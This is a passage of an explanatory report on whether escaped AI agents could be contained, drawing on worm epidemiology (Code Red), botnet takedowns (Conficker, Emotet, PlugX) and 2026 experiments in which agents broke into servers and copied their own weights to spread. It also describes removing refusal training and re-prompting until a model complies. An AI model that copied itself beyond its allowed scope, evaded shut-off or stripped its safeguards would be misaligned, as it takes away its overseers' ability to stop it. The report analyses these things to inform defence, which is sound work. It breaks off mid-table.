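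Sudden advances could break this pattern. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In CAISI's test of how well models write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

Shutting off a hosted model might also lengthen the lag between hosted and open models. If open models are trained on a hosted model's answers, closing it would cut off that training material. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

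### Safeguards in a file that users can change

A developer who cannot recall a model might try to build in limits that stay with every copy. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. CAISI mentions abliteration, a technique that finds the internal signal behind a model's refusals and removes it.

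Attackers may not need to change the weights. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when the testers used known tricks to get around its training. But it never refused the ten exploit-writing tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI asked again until it complied. These tests used only prompting. CAISI did not test any models with their refusals removed, so its results don't show whether a safeguard would survive deliberate retraining.

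A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill. This works better for specialised knowledge about pathogens than for hacking, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

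Even a safeguard that survived every modification would only limit what the model can do. The developer has to choose those limits before release, and could not use them to stop a copy that later caused harm in an unexpected way.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release can point to the June suspension, when one official ended access to two models for users around the world. S&P Global (2026) reports that there was no interagency review, and the head of the export control bureau told Congress that none was required. An operator with its own copy of an open model would not have lost access. AISI lists this reliability as a benefit of open models, along with privacy, since operators don't have to send their data back to the provider.

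Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation, and some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their own systems and keep using it if a hosted model is withdrawn. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. If the June suspension was a mistake, users lost 18 days of access, whereas the harm from mistakenly publishing a model can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai can't withdraw that ability from people who already have the weights.

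Much of the disagreement is about what a new model adds to the open models that already exist. Withholding a model hardly hinders attackers if other open models have the same abilities, and it takes away the benefits of openness. But publishing a model that is well ahead of the others gives attackers new abilities and permanently gives up the option of shutting it off. Waiting a few months would give defenders time to repair flaws and would keep most of the benefits, but only if other developers with similar models also wait.

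How useful shut-off is as a defence therefore depends heavily on the type of deployment. The table shows who can act in each case. If an agent has left programs or passwords on other people's systems, the owners of those systems also have to help clean up.

| Deployment | Who can confine the agent | Who can shut it off | Who can clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs its own agent | Provider | Provider | Provider |
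| Operator uses a hosted model | Operator; provider can filter requests | Operator; provider can withdraw its model | Operator |
| Operator uses an open-weight model through a hosting company | Operator; host can filter requests | Operator; host can withdraw its service | Operator |
| Operator runs an open-weight model on rented machines | Operator; cloud company can limit network access | Operator; cloud company can end the rental | Operator and cloud company |
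| Operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Agent has copied itself to other people's machines | Owner of each machine | Owner of each machine; network companies can block traffic | Owner of each machine |

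## How fast and how completely a worm must be blocked

Once many people are running copies of an agent on their machines, network companies are the only outsiders who can act against large numbers of those copies at once. Research on computer worms gives the best available figures for how quickly these companies would have to act and how many would have to take part. Moore and colleagues derived such figures from the Code Red outbreak of July 2001. They judged a defence mainly by its reaction time and its coverage. Reaction time is the time between a machine's infection and the defence acting on it, including the time needed to detect the infection and distribute that information. Coverage is the share of network paths on which the defence can block traffic.

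### The growth of Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent probes to them, and any machine with the flaw that received a probe became infected too. Moore and colleagues described the spread with a standard model of epidemics in which any individual can infect any other:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, t is time, and di/dt is the rate at which the infected share grows. The term 1 − i is the share still open to infection. The contact rate β is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. For a worm that probes at random,

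β = rN / 2^32

where r is the number of probes an infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible internet addresses under the system then in use.

About one address in 11,930 belonged to one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. At 10 probes a second, an infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to find its first vulnerable machine, so β was about 3 an hour.

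Early in an outbreak, almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially. It doubles every ln 2/β, which is about 14 minutes for Code Red. This is shorter than the 20 minutes an infected machine takes on average to infect another, because new victims start probing at once. In 14 minutes, the original machine infects an average of 0.69 others, and those machines and their victims infect another 0.31. Starting from one machine, the formula gives about 420 infected machines after two hours, 8,500 after three, and half of all vulnerable machines after a little over four. Growth then slows because more probes reach machines that are already infected.

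How fast a worm spreads depends heavily on luck in the first few infections. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but in about five of the 100 it infected more than 80%. Moore and colleagues therefore tested defences against the 95th percentile, because a defence that can handle only the average outbreak will fail regularly.

Code Red spread more slowly than the formula predicts. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the same equation to probes recorded at one site and got a contact rate of 1.8 an hour. At that rate, an infected machine needs about 33 minutes to find its first victim. The formula ignores firewalls, slow connections and switched-off machines, which may account for the difference. The 20-minute figure is therefore somewhat pessimistic for Code Red.

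### Stopping each copy before it makes another

One way to contain a worm is to block the addresses of infected machines. Moore and colleagues simulated an ideal version, in which every uninfected machine on the internet learns the address of each infected machine after a fixed reaction time and then ignores it. With any reaction time under 20 minutes, the defence held infection to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, which they counted as fully effective.

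This is the same 20 minutes that an infected machine needs to find a victim. If R is the reaction time, each copy makes an average of βR new copies before the defence blocks it. At R = 1/β, the average is exactly one. With a shorter reaction time, some copies still find one or more victims before they are blocked, but each generation tends to be smaller than the one before, and the outbreak fades. With a reaction time of 10 minutes, for instance, each copy makes half a copy on average, and an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches about two machines in all.

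Infections rise steeply when the reaction time is just above 20 minutes. With a reaction time of two hours or more, the worm reached every vulnerable machine within the simulated day. At 30 minutes, each copy infects an average of 1.5 others at first and fewer as uninfected machines run out, and the standard equation for such an outbreak predicts that it ends with just under 60% of vulnerable machines infected. Moore and colleagues therefore overstate the damage when they say that any reaction time over 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine.

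*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proved a more general form of the condition. A worm is certain to die out if each copy makes on average no more than one new copy, and otherwise it has some chance of growing without limit. For a randomly probing worm, this means limiting each infected machine to 2^32/N probes, or 11,930 for Code Red. The limit applies to the total number of probes, regardless of speed, so a fast worm reaches it within seconds or minutes, while a slow one may take months.

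Sellke and colleagues proposed enforcing such a limit directly, by capping the number of different addresses that any machine may contact over several weeks. They calculated that with a cap of 10,000, there was a 99% probability that Code Red would infect fewer than 360 machines. The cap works without anyone detecting the worm, and few ordinary users would reach it. But it has to be in place on the machines beforehand, and it must be lower when more machines are vulnerable. If 3.6 million machines had been vulnerable to Code Red, the cap would have had to be below 1,200.

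### The epidemic threshold

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM had found a similar threshold in the early 1990s, when viruses travelled mostly on floppy disks. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, explain it with two rates. A virus's birth rate is how fast an infected computer infects others, and its death rate is how fast people find and clean infected computers. If the birth rate is below the death rate, the virus may reach a few machines but will disappear. If it is above, the virus may still die out by chance, but once established it spreads until computers are being cleaned as fast as they are infected.

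In a simulation of 100 computers with a birth rate 10% below the death rate, the infection died out after reaching a handful of machines. When births outpaced deaths five to one, the infection rose to a lasting plateau. (The simplest equation of this kind puts the plateau at 1 − 1/5, or 80% of machines.)

The threshold helps explain why most viruses of the period were rare. IBM tracked several hundred thousand office computers for six years and saw fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses in real incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses being below the threshold. Defenders therefore need to remove copies faster than new ones appear, which they can do without catching every copy.

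However, people cannot remove copies of a fast worm quickly enough. Moore and colleagues point out that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than earlier viruses, while repair is about as fast as before. At three new infections an hour, a copy of Code Red could make more than 1,100 others in the sixteen days that most owners took to repair the flaw, if it never ran short of machines to infect. Repair alone would have had to be over 1,000 times faster to stop the worm, which is why Moore and colleagues looked at blocking traffic instead.

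### Filtering what the copies have in common

Defenders who block by address have to block each infected machine separately, because each has a different address. Content filtering avoids this by searching traffic for a signature, a string of data that appears in every copy of the worm. Once defenders have the signature, they can block copies from infected machines they haven't identified.

In the same ideal setting, content filtering kept Code Red below 1% of its targets with any reaction time under two hours, six times as long as address blocking allowed. Address blocking must cut off each infected machine within 20 minutes of its infection. With content filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filters go on and then stops, so the deadline is the time it needs to infect 1% of its targets.

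Both deadlines get shorter as worms get faster. If a worm sends 100 probes a second, address blocking has to start within 3 minutes, or content filtering within 18 minutes, to hold infection to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering has to start within about 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not react this fast, so detection and filtering would have to be automatic.

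The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 infected about 75,000 machines in under fifteen minutes, and even faster worms were plausible. Staniford and colleagues described worms that would carry a list of targets, prepared in advance, and split it with each newly infected machine, so that few probes would be wasted. They estimated that a worm with a list of every vulnerable machine on the internet could infect most of them in tens of seconds.

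Content filtering is less effective against a polymorphic worm, which changes its code as it spreads, because a signature taken from one copy may not match the next. In the extreme case, defenders need a separate signature for each infected machine, and Moore and colleagues note that content filtering then performs no better than address blocking. For a worm as fast as Code Red, the deadline would fall from two hours to 20 minutes. This case matters more with AI-driven worms, because a model can rewrite the code for each new target.

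Defenders can also gain time by slowing the worm. Software can limit how many new addresses a machine contacts per second, which few ordinary users would notice. Cutting Code Red's probes from 10 a second to one would lengthen the 20-minute deadline to more than three hours. Growth would still be exponential, so the limit helps only if another defence takes effect in the extra time. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) simulated such a combination on a network of 1,000 machines behind 100 gateways. The gateways limited outgoing connections and warned one another of suspicious traffic, and each began filtering after enough warnings. The combination slowed infection substantially more than either method alone. But a slow worm can stay under the connection limit, and if it is slow enough it may never trigger enough warnings to start the filtering.

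### A few carriers or many volunteers

All these deadlines assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. To see what happens when only some do, Moore and colleagues built a map of the internet from the routing data of July 19, 2001, the day Code Red took off. The map contained 11,582 separately run networks, and they placed on it about 339,000 of the machines that the worm had infected. They then simulated content filtering with a two-hour reaction time under two arrangements. In one, a random selection of networks had filters at the edges of their customers' systems. In the other, the carriers with the most connections to other networks filtered everything that passed through them.

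| Who filters | Worm's probes per second | Paths between vulnerable machines covered | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in 75% of networks | 10 | 74.6% | Over 25% |
| 20 largest carriers | 10 | 95.0% | Under half |
| 40 largest carriers | 10 | 98.2% | Under 5% |
| 100 largest carriers | 100 | 98.9% | 18% at best |

Filtering by forty carriers worked far better than filtering by the customers of more than 8,000 networks. A customer's filter only protects traffic entering or leaving the customer's own system, so it can't stop probes between outsiders. A large carrier handles traffic between thousands of other networks and can block probes between machines whose owners have installed no filters. The ten largest carriers alone covered 88% of the paths.

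*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extended the epidemic threshold to networks of any shape. The threshold depends on a single number, the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix. Highly connected points raise this number and make an epidemic easier to start, so protecting a few of them can help more than protecting many ordinary ones.

But filters at the 100 largest carriers could not keep infection below 18% against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, even when they reacted in under a second. Moore and colleagues attribute this to paths that avoid all 100 carriers, which make up 0.3% of paths between networks and 1.1% of paths between individual machines. Some paths would remain open even if every network took part, probably because traffic between two machines on the same network never crosses a filter. A worm that gets into a large network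 can then infect the rest of it from inside.

A small gap matters so much because the worm keeps using it. If filters cover a share c of the paths and the open paths are spread evenly, the contact rate falls from β to β(1 − c). Let D be the time until somebody repairs an infected machine. Each copy then makes β(1 − c)D others on average, and the worm dies out only if this number is one or less. Stopping Code Red would require at least 98.6% coverage if owners repaired their machines within 24 hours, and 99.9% if they took sixteen days. A worm ten times as fast would require nearly 99.9% coverage even with repair within a day. These figures are rough because real gaps are uneven, but they show that slow repair requires nearly complete coverage.

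The simulation leaves out the practical difficulties of the carrier approach. Carriers would have to inspect the contents of an enormous amount of traffic, agree on signatures within minutes and switch on filters together. A bad signature would block legitimate traffic everywhere at once. Moore and colleagues called the task daunting, although it would involve only a few dozen companies.

### Repair after the outbreak

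Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on June 26, more than three weeks before the main outbreak. To find out how many owners installed it afterwards, Moore, Shannon and claffy (*Code-Red*, 2002) tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day from July 24 to August 28. In the last week of July, the share of repaired machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on August 1.

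The worm had stopped probing at midnight on July 19, as its author had programmed it to. Staniford and colleagues report that machines with wrong clocks kept it going until August, when it became active again everywhere. On August 1 it reached about 275,000 addresses, compared with 359,000 in July. Its contact rate was 0.7 an hour, about 40% of the July figure. Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that more than half of the vulnerable machines had been repaired, but the survey found that only about a third had been. Some owners may have blocked the worm's traffic or disconnected their machines without installing the fix.

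Many of the affected owners were hard to reach. The number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which would not happen with real web servers. Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Restarting a machine removed the worm but left the flaw, so the machine could be reinfected. Some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the fix. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001), Moore and Shannon note that the worm had infected one of Microsoft's update servers.

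Repair also varied widely between countries. By August 14, owners had repaired about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The United States had 44% of all infected machines, more than any other country. Even if American owners had repaired every one of them before the outbreak, the worm would have needed only about 15 minutes longer to find its first victim, 35 minutes instead of 20.

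### A model of the internet of 2001

The model assumes that every infected machine probes at the same rate and picks targets at random from the whole internet, that a probe infects a vulnerable machine instantly, and that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed. Code Red chose targets almost at random, but its successors did not. Code Red II, a separate worm released in August 2001, sent seven out of eight probes to addresses near the infected machine, where similar software was more likely to be running. Moore and colleagues think a higher β can stand in for such targeting, but a single rate cannot show how an infection jumps between networks and then spreads through each one.

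The internet has also changed. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a carrier usually cannot search it for a worm's signature, although it can still block addresses. Home routers hide many machines from unsolicited probes. The newer address system has 2^128 addresses, far too many for a worm to search at random. The coverage figures come from a 25-year-old routing map, so 40 carriers may not be enough today.

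To contain a worm, defenders must hold each copy to fewer than one new copy on average, whatever the size of the address space. For a worm that chooses its targets, the contact rate is the number of attempts per hour multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If a copy makes one attempt an hour and one in ten succeeds, defenders have ten hours to stop it. At sixty attempts an hour with the same success rate, they have ten minutes.

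## What past campaigns against worms and botnets achieved

Even after a worm stops spreading, every machine it has reached needs cleaning. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that this work is never complete. Conficker provides the longest record for testing that premise. This worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and joined millions of them into a botnet, a set of infected machines that take orders from one controller. Defenders can fight a botnet by cutting the controller's link to the machines or by removing the program from each machine. With Conficker they largely cut the link, but millions of machines stayed infected.

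### Conficker's list of names

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. By then the worm's author had released a second version, which disabled popular antivirus programs and could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords.

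Earlier botnets received their orders from a few fixed addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker instead computed a new list of 250 domain names every day, and each infected machine tried to contact them all. Its author could compute the same list and needed to register only one name to reach the machines, so defenders had to control all 250 names every day to prevent this.

Researchers soon worked out the formula Conficker used to generate domain names, so they could register the names in advance. The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and Srizbi's authors regained control. Researchers working against Conficker also paid for names themselves at first. Then ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, waived its fees, and the three companies that managed .com, .net, .org,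 .info and .biz joined in. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block names ending in .cn. When the volunteers announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group on February 12, 2009, they had registered every name for the next ten days.

Defenders pointed the domain names that Conficker used at their own servers, called sinkholes, which logged every machine that made contact. But they could not simply send those machines a removal program. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) explains that Conficker rejected any code without a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only the worm's author had the signing key.

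### From 250 names a day to 50,000

In late February the worm's author released Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over more than 100 domain endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries. The working group had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries, and ICANN had never attempted an emergency effort on this scale. Most of the national registries cooperated, but some wanted a court order first. Piscitello points out that even a one-day delay can defeat the defence when the list changes daily.

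Suppose each name had a one in 10,000 chance of slipping past the working group. With 250 names a day, the group would have about a 47% chance of missing none in 30 days. With 50,000 a day, it would miss about five names every day. However, each machine running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If machines chose at random, the worm's author could use one missed name to reach only about 1% of them that day. A missed name on the old list would let the author reach every machine that used that list.

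In March the working group failed to register two or three domain names (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and more machines upgraded to version C. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. April 1 passed quietly, but about a week later the author sent an update through a new channel that let infected machines pass code directly to one another. This channel did not use domain names, so blocking them did not stop the update, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus software, at $50 to $100 each.

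### Control denied, machines still infected

Members of the working group considered keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet their biggest success, and nearly all of the 15 members the Rendon Group interviewed agreed. That fairly describes what happened to the older versions after March 2009, but the fake antivirus campaign shows that the author could still use version C. Interviewees also thought a determined author would have found a gap in the registrations, and the Rendon Group had the impression that this one had not tried very hard. The working group's effort is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen against a persistent opponent.

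Some members of the Conficker Working Group called their attempt to clean infected machines an "absolute failure", and others said they had "barely even touched" the problem. A year after Conficker appeared, its older versions were still on five to thirteen million computers. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned. Infected USB drives put the worm back on cleaned computers, and many people with counterfeit copies of Windows did not install updates.

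Version C declined much faster, from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. According to the Rendon Group's list of variants, version C could update infected machines but not infect new ones. If that is correct, the contrast suggests that new infections were replacing the machines that people cleaned. However, Piscitello's list describes version C as spreading much like its predecessor.

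The failure to clean machines also made it harder to keep the author out, because the group had to keep registering domain names for as long as infected machines looked for them. Members complained of burnout, and some national registries eventually said they would stop blocking names for version C.

### Six years of clean-up

The sinkholes kept collecting data long after the worm's author had abandoned the botnet. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly people cleaned their machines in 62 countries. Because no attacker was updating the worm, a decline in infections mostly reflected what owners, internet providers and software companies did.

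The logs record internet addresses, which are an unreliable guide to the number of machines. A German provider typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear as seven in a week. Dutch customers could keep an address for months. To reduce this problem, Asghari and colleagues counted the different addresses seen in each hour, then divided the count by the number of broadband subscribers in the country. They fitted each country's figures with a curve that rises, levels off at a peak, and then falls by a constant percentage each week.

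In the median country, Conficker infections fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. At the median rate, the number of infected machines halves about every year and a half, so a botnet of one million would take almost 15 years to shrink to 1,000. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Conficker's victims therefore seem to have been slower than other people to replace their computers.

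Several countries had set up national anti-botnet centres, which collect data on infected machines, alert internet providers and help customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections. Their comparison of the rates of decline in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Only seven of the countries compared had centres, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

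Some providers may have ignored Conficker because its author no longer controlled it. But infected machines were often open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs (6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day). Two North American providers that did warn customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected.

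National conditions were much better at predicting how bad the infection became. Rates of unlicensed software and scores on an index of digital development explained 78% of the variation in peak infection between countries, after adjustment for the use of Windows XP and Vista. Peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed software as in those with low rates, and about 2.2 times as high in countries with low development scores as in those with high scores. According to the study's conclusion, these factors also influenced clean-up, but the regression covers only the peak. Belarus, for example, had a peak well above the median but the fastest decline of all.

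The researchers recommended installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies of Windows. That would help owners who never read warnings, but not if the malware had already disabled updates, as Conficker did.

### Removing malware remotely

Police have since used botnets' own control channels to remove malware without waiting for the computers' owners to act. The largest such operation targeted Emotet, which spread through spam email and installed other criminals' malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that police in several countries gained access to Emotet's servers in January 2021 and identified about 1.6 million infected computers. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected machines downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the machines off from Emotet's operators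 but did not remove other malware Emotet had already installed.

The police file also contained an uninstall command, set for April 25. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of computers affected at roughly one million. The clean-up was far more complete than Conficker's and needed no action from owners. But removing the old copies did not stop Emotet's operators from releasing new ones, and in November 2021 they began rebuilding the botnet with the help of another, TrickBot.

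The PlugX operation began with a botnet that its operators had abandoned. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used PlugX to steal information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) describes how the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address of a control server for $7. Over six months, machines at 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, including 90,000 to 100,000 addresses each day. Anyone else could have taken over the server's address and used it to attack the same machines.

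Sekoia found that it could order PlugX to delete itself. The Record reports that the researchers worried about the legal consequences of doing this on other people's computers, so Sekoia offered the method to governments and built a portal where national authorities could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. The campaign's legal framework covered ten countries, according to The Hacker News (2024). In the United States, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025.

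Even if none of these overlap, they add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the server on a typical day. The comparison is rough because several computers can share an address. The removal command worked, and the need for legal permission seems to have been the main limit on its use.

### Permission to change someone else's computer

Deleting a file from a stranger's computer without permission would normally be illegal, even if the file is malware. So in the United States, the FBI gets a search warrant. In its 2023 application for the Qakbot botnet, the FBI asked to "seize or copy" data that it called evidence and instruments of a crime (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). On this reasoning, police may seize malware even from a victim's computer.

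A magistrate judge's authority used to be mostly limited to her own district, which made it hard to get one warrant for thousands of computers. In *United States v. Werdene* (2018), the Third Circuit found that a warrant to search the computers of a criminal website's users around the world had violated the federal rule then in force, but it let prosecutors use the evidence. An amended rule, quoted in a U.S. Department of Justice warrant application, lets one judge authorise remote searches and seizures when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The drafters explained that investigators may install software on many victims' computers under a single warrant.

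Warrants can also limit what investigators do once they have access. The proposed warrant filed with *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021) would have let federal agents take specified steps against Emotet, but not copy other content or otherwise change how the computers worked. The FBI tested the PlugX removal command beforehand to check that it did not affect legitimate functions. It then notified owners through their internet providers, since most did not know they had been infected.

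The PlugX warrants covered computers in the United States. An American judge's warrant does not give permission on behalf of another country, so other governments decided whether to clean machines on their own territory. This arrangement respected national authority but left machines infected wherever a government did not take part.

In the Emotet operation, by contrast, police changed files on servers within their own jurisdictions, and infected machines all over the world downloaded them. The Justice Department names nine countries that took part or assisted, far fewer than the number with infected computers. This method made the clean-up much more complete, but it also meant that police in a few countries changed software on computers in many others. A government might welcome that when the target is a criminal botnet and still object to the precedent. Cybercrime treaties settle only some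 of the questions this raises.

### Microsoft's quarantine proposal

In October 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed making internet providers responsible for infected computers. A provider would cut an infected machine off from the wider internet, clean and update it, and then reconnect it. This would affect even owners who ignored emailed warnings from a national centre.

In *Internet Quarantines*, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought the proposal to quarantine infected computers was worth considering, because they endanger other people's machines. Universities and companies already used similar systems on their own networks, but he expected malware authors to try to evade a quarantine that covered the whole internet. He also asked who would decide which machines to disconnect and how an owner could appeal, since some people might rely on the connection for their only telephone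 or a medical device. He worried that governments and copyright holders would want to use the power to disconnect people for other purposes.

A reader added that a quarantine, like address blocking, has to start before an infected machine infects, on average, one other. If a provider's staff had to investigate first, the quarantine would come too late to stop a fast worm, but it could still help with a slow infection or with machines that stay infected for years.

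Some providers already did something similar. Roland Dobbins, a former Cisco employee, commented on Schneier's essay that the American provider Qwest had been quarantining machines for suspicious behavior since 2006. Another commenter complained that Qwest required customers to install a particular antivirus product and showed them no evidence of an infection.

The milder approach of warning customers became more common. By 2015, according to Asghari and colleagues, the OECD, the US Federal Communications Commission and the European Union's network security agency had all called on providers to contact customers with infected machines and help them. Providers could still disconnect a machine, but the national centres relied mainly on warnings and voluntary help. The Conficker study therefore provides little evidence about whether compulsory quarantine would have worked.

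### Why these campaigns partly succeeded

All these campaigns depended on a control channel that defenders could block or take over. Machines infected with Emotet would install an update from whoever controlled the server. Conficker accepted only code signed by its author, so defenders could not send it a removal program, but they could block the author's orders until machines infected with version C began passing code to one another. Blocking or taking over a control channel would do little against a program that needs no orders.

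Defenders also had an easier job because the channels ran through only a few organisations. Three companies managed all five domain endings that the first version of Conficker used, and machines infected with PlugX contacted a single address. When Conficker's author spread the domain names over more than 100 endings, defenders needed help from many more organisations, any of which could refuse or make a mistake.

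Finally, the owners had no reason to keep the malware. Many ignored warnings or delayed updates, but they did not try to restore it after the police removed it. An owner who wanted to keep it could have blocked the removal command or reinstalled the program from a backup, and the police would then have had to find and seize the machine.

Taken literally, the fourth premise is true, because copies remained after the Conficker and PlugX campaigns and Emotet came back. But most machines infected with Conficker did little further harm through the worm itself once its author lost control of them. When malware depends on an operator's commands, defenders can prevent much of the damage without finding every copy.

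## Where AI agents resemble worms and where they do not

Conficker depended on orders that defenders could intercept, but an AI agent with its own copy of a model can choose its next action without orders. This is one reason people who worry about escaped agents compare them with worms. The comparison supports the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that one uncontained agent can spread or do serious harm before anyone responds.

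Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, as warning that the world is quickly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. An agent's weights, harness and instructions are all files. If the agent can break into another computer and copy those files there, the new copy can do the same. Each copy has its own model, so no provider can cut it off. Patching one flaw may not stop the copies, because the model can look for another.

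Two research groups tested parts of this argument in 2026. The programs in their experiments installed new agents on machines that had none, whereas AgentWorm passes instructions between agents that people have already installed.

### Two experiments with spreading agents

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and did not guide the worm after it started.

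On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm used no commercial AI service, so no provider could have stopped it by closing an account.

Many attempts failed, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code it wrote. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, multiplied the success rates of the separate stages and estimated that a complete attempt succeeds about 37% of the time. The worm still spread widely because other copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

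The network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. Every machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They served all the worm's model calls from a shared pool of GPUs to run several experiments at once, so new copies did not have to set up the model on a captured machine. In a separate test of that setup, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

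*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a Palisade experiment in which each agent was told which server to attack. The agent had to break in, transfer the model's weights and harness, and start a copy that answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, did this in 16 (33%) of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task.

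Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, again excluding refusals. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. The Claude models are hosted and have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install a larger Qwen model instead. The copies had Qwen's abilities, and Anthropic could have cut off the Opus agent that made them.

Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and let it continue alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different planted flaw. This run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

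The targets were easy to attack because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details that real web applications rarely expose. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism. He valued the research but thought the results would look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring.

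### How many attempts a copy needs

Like a worm, an AI agent keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy must make more than 1/p attempts on average. The table applies this to the success rates that Air and colleagues measured against their first target.

| Model making the attempts | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Attempts needed to average more than one copy |
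|---|---|---|
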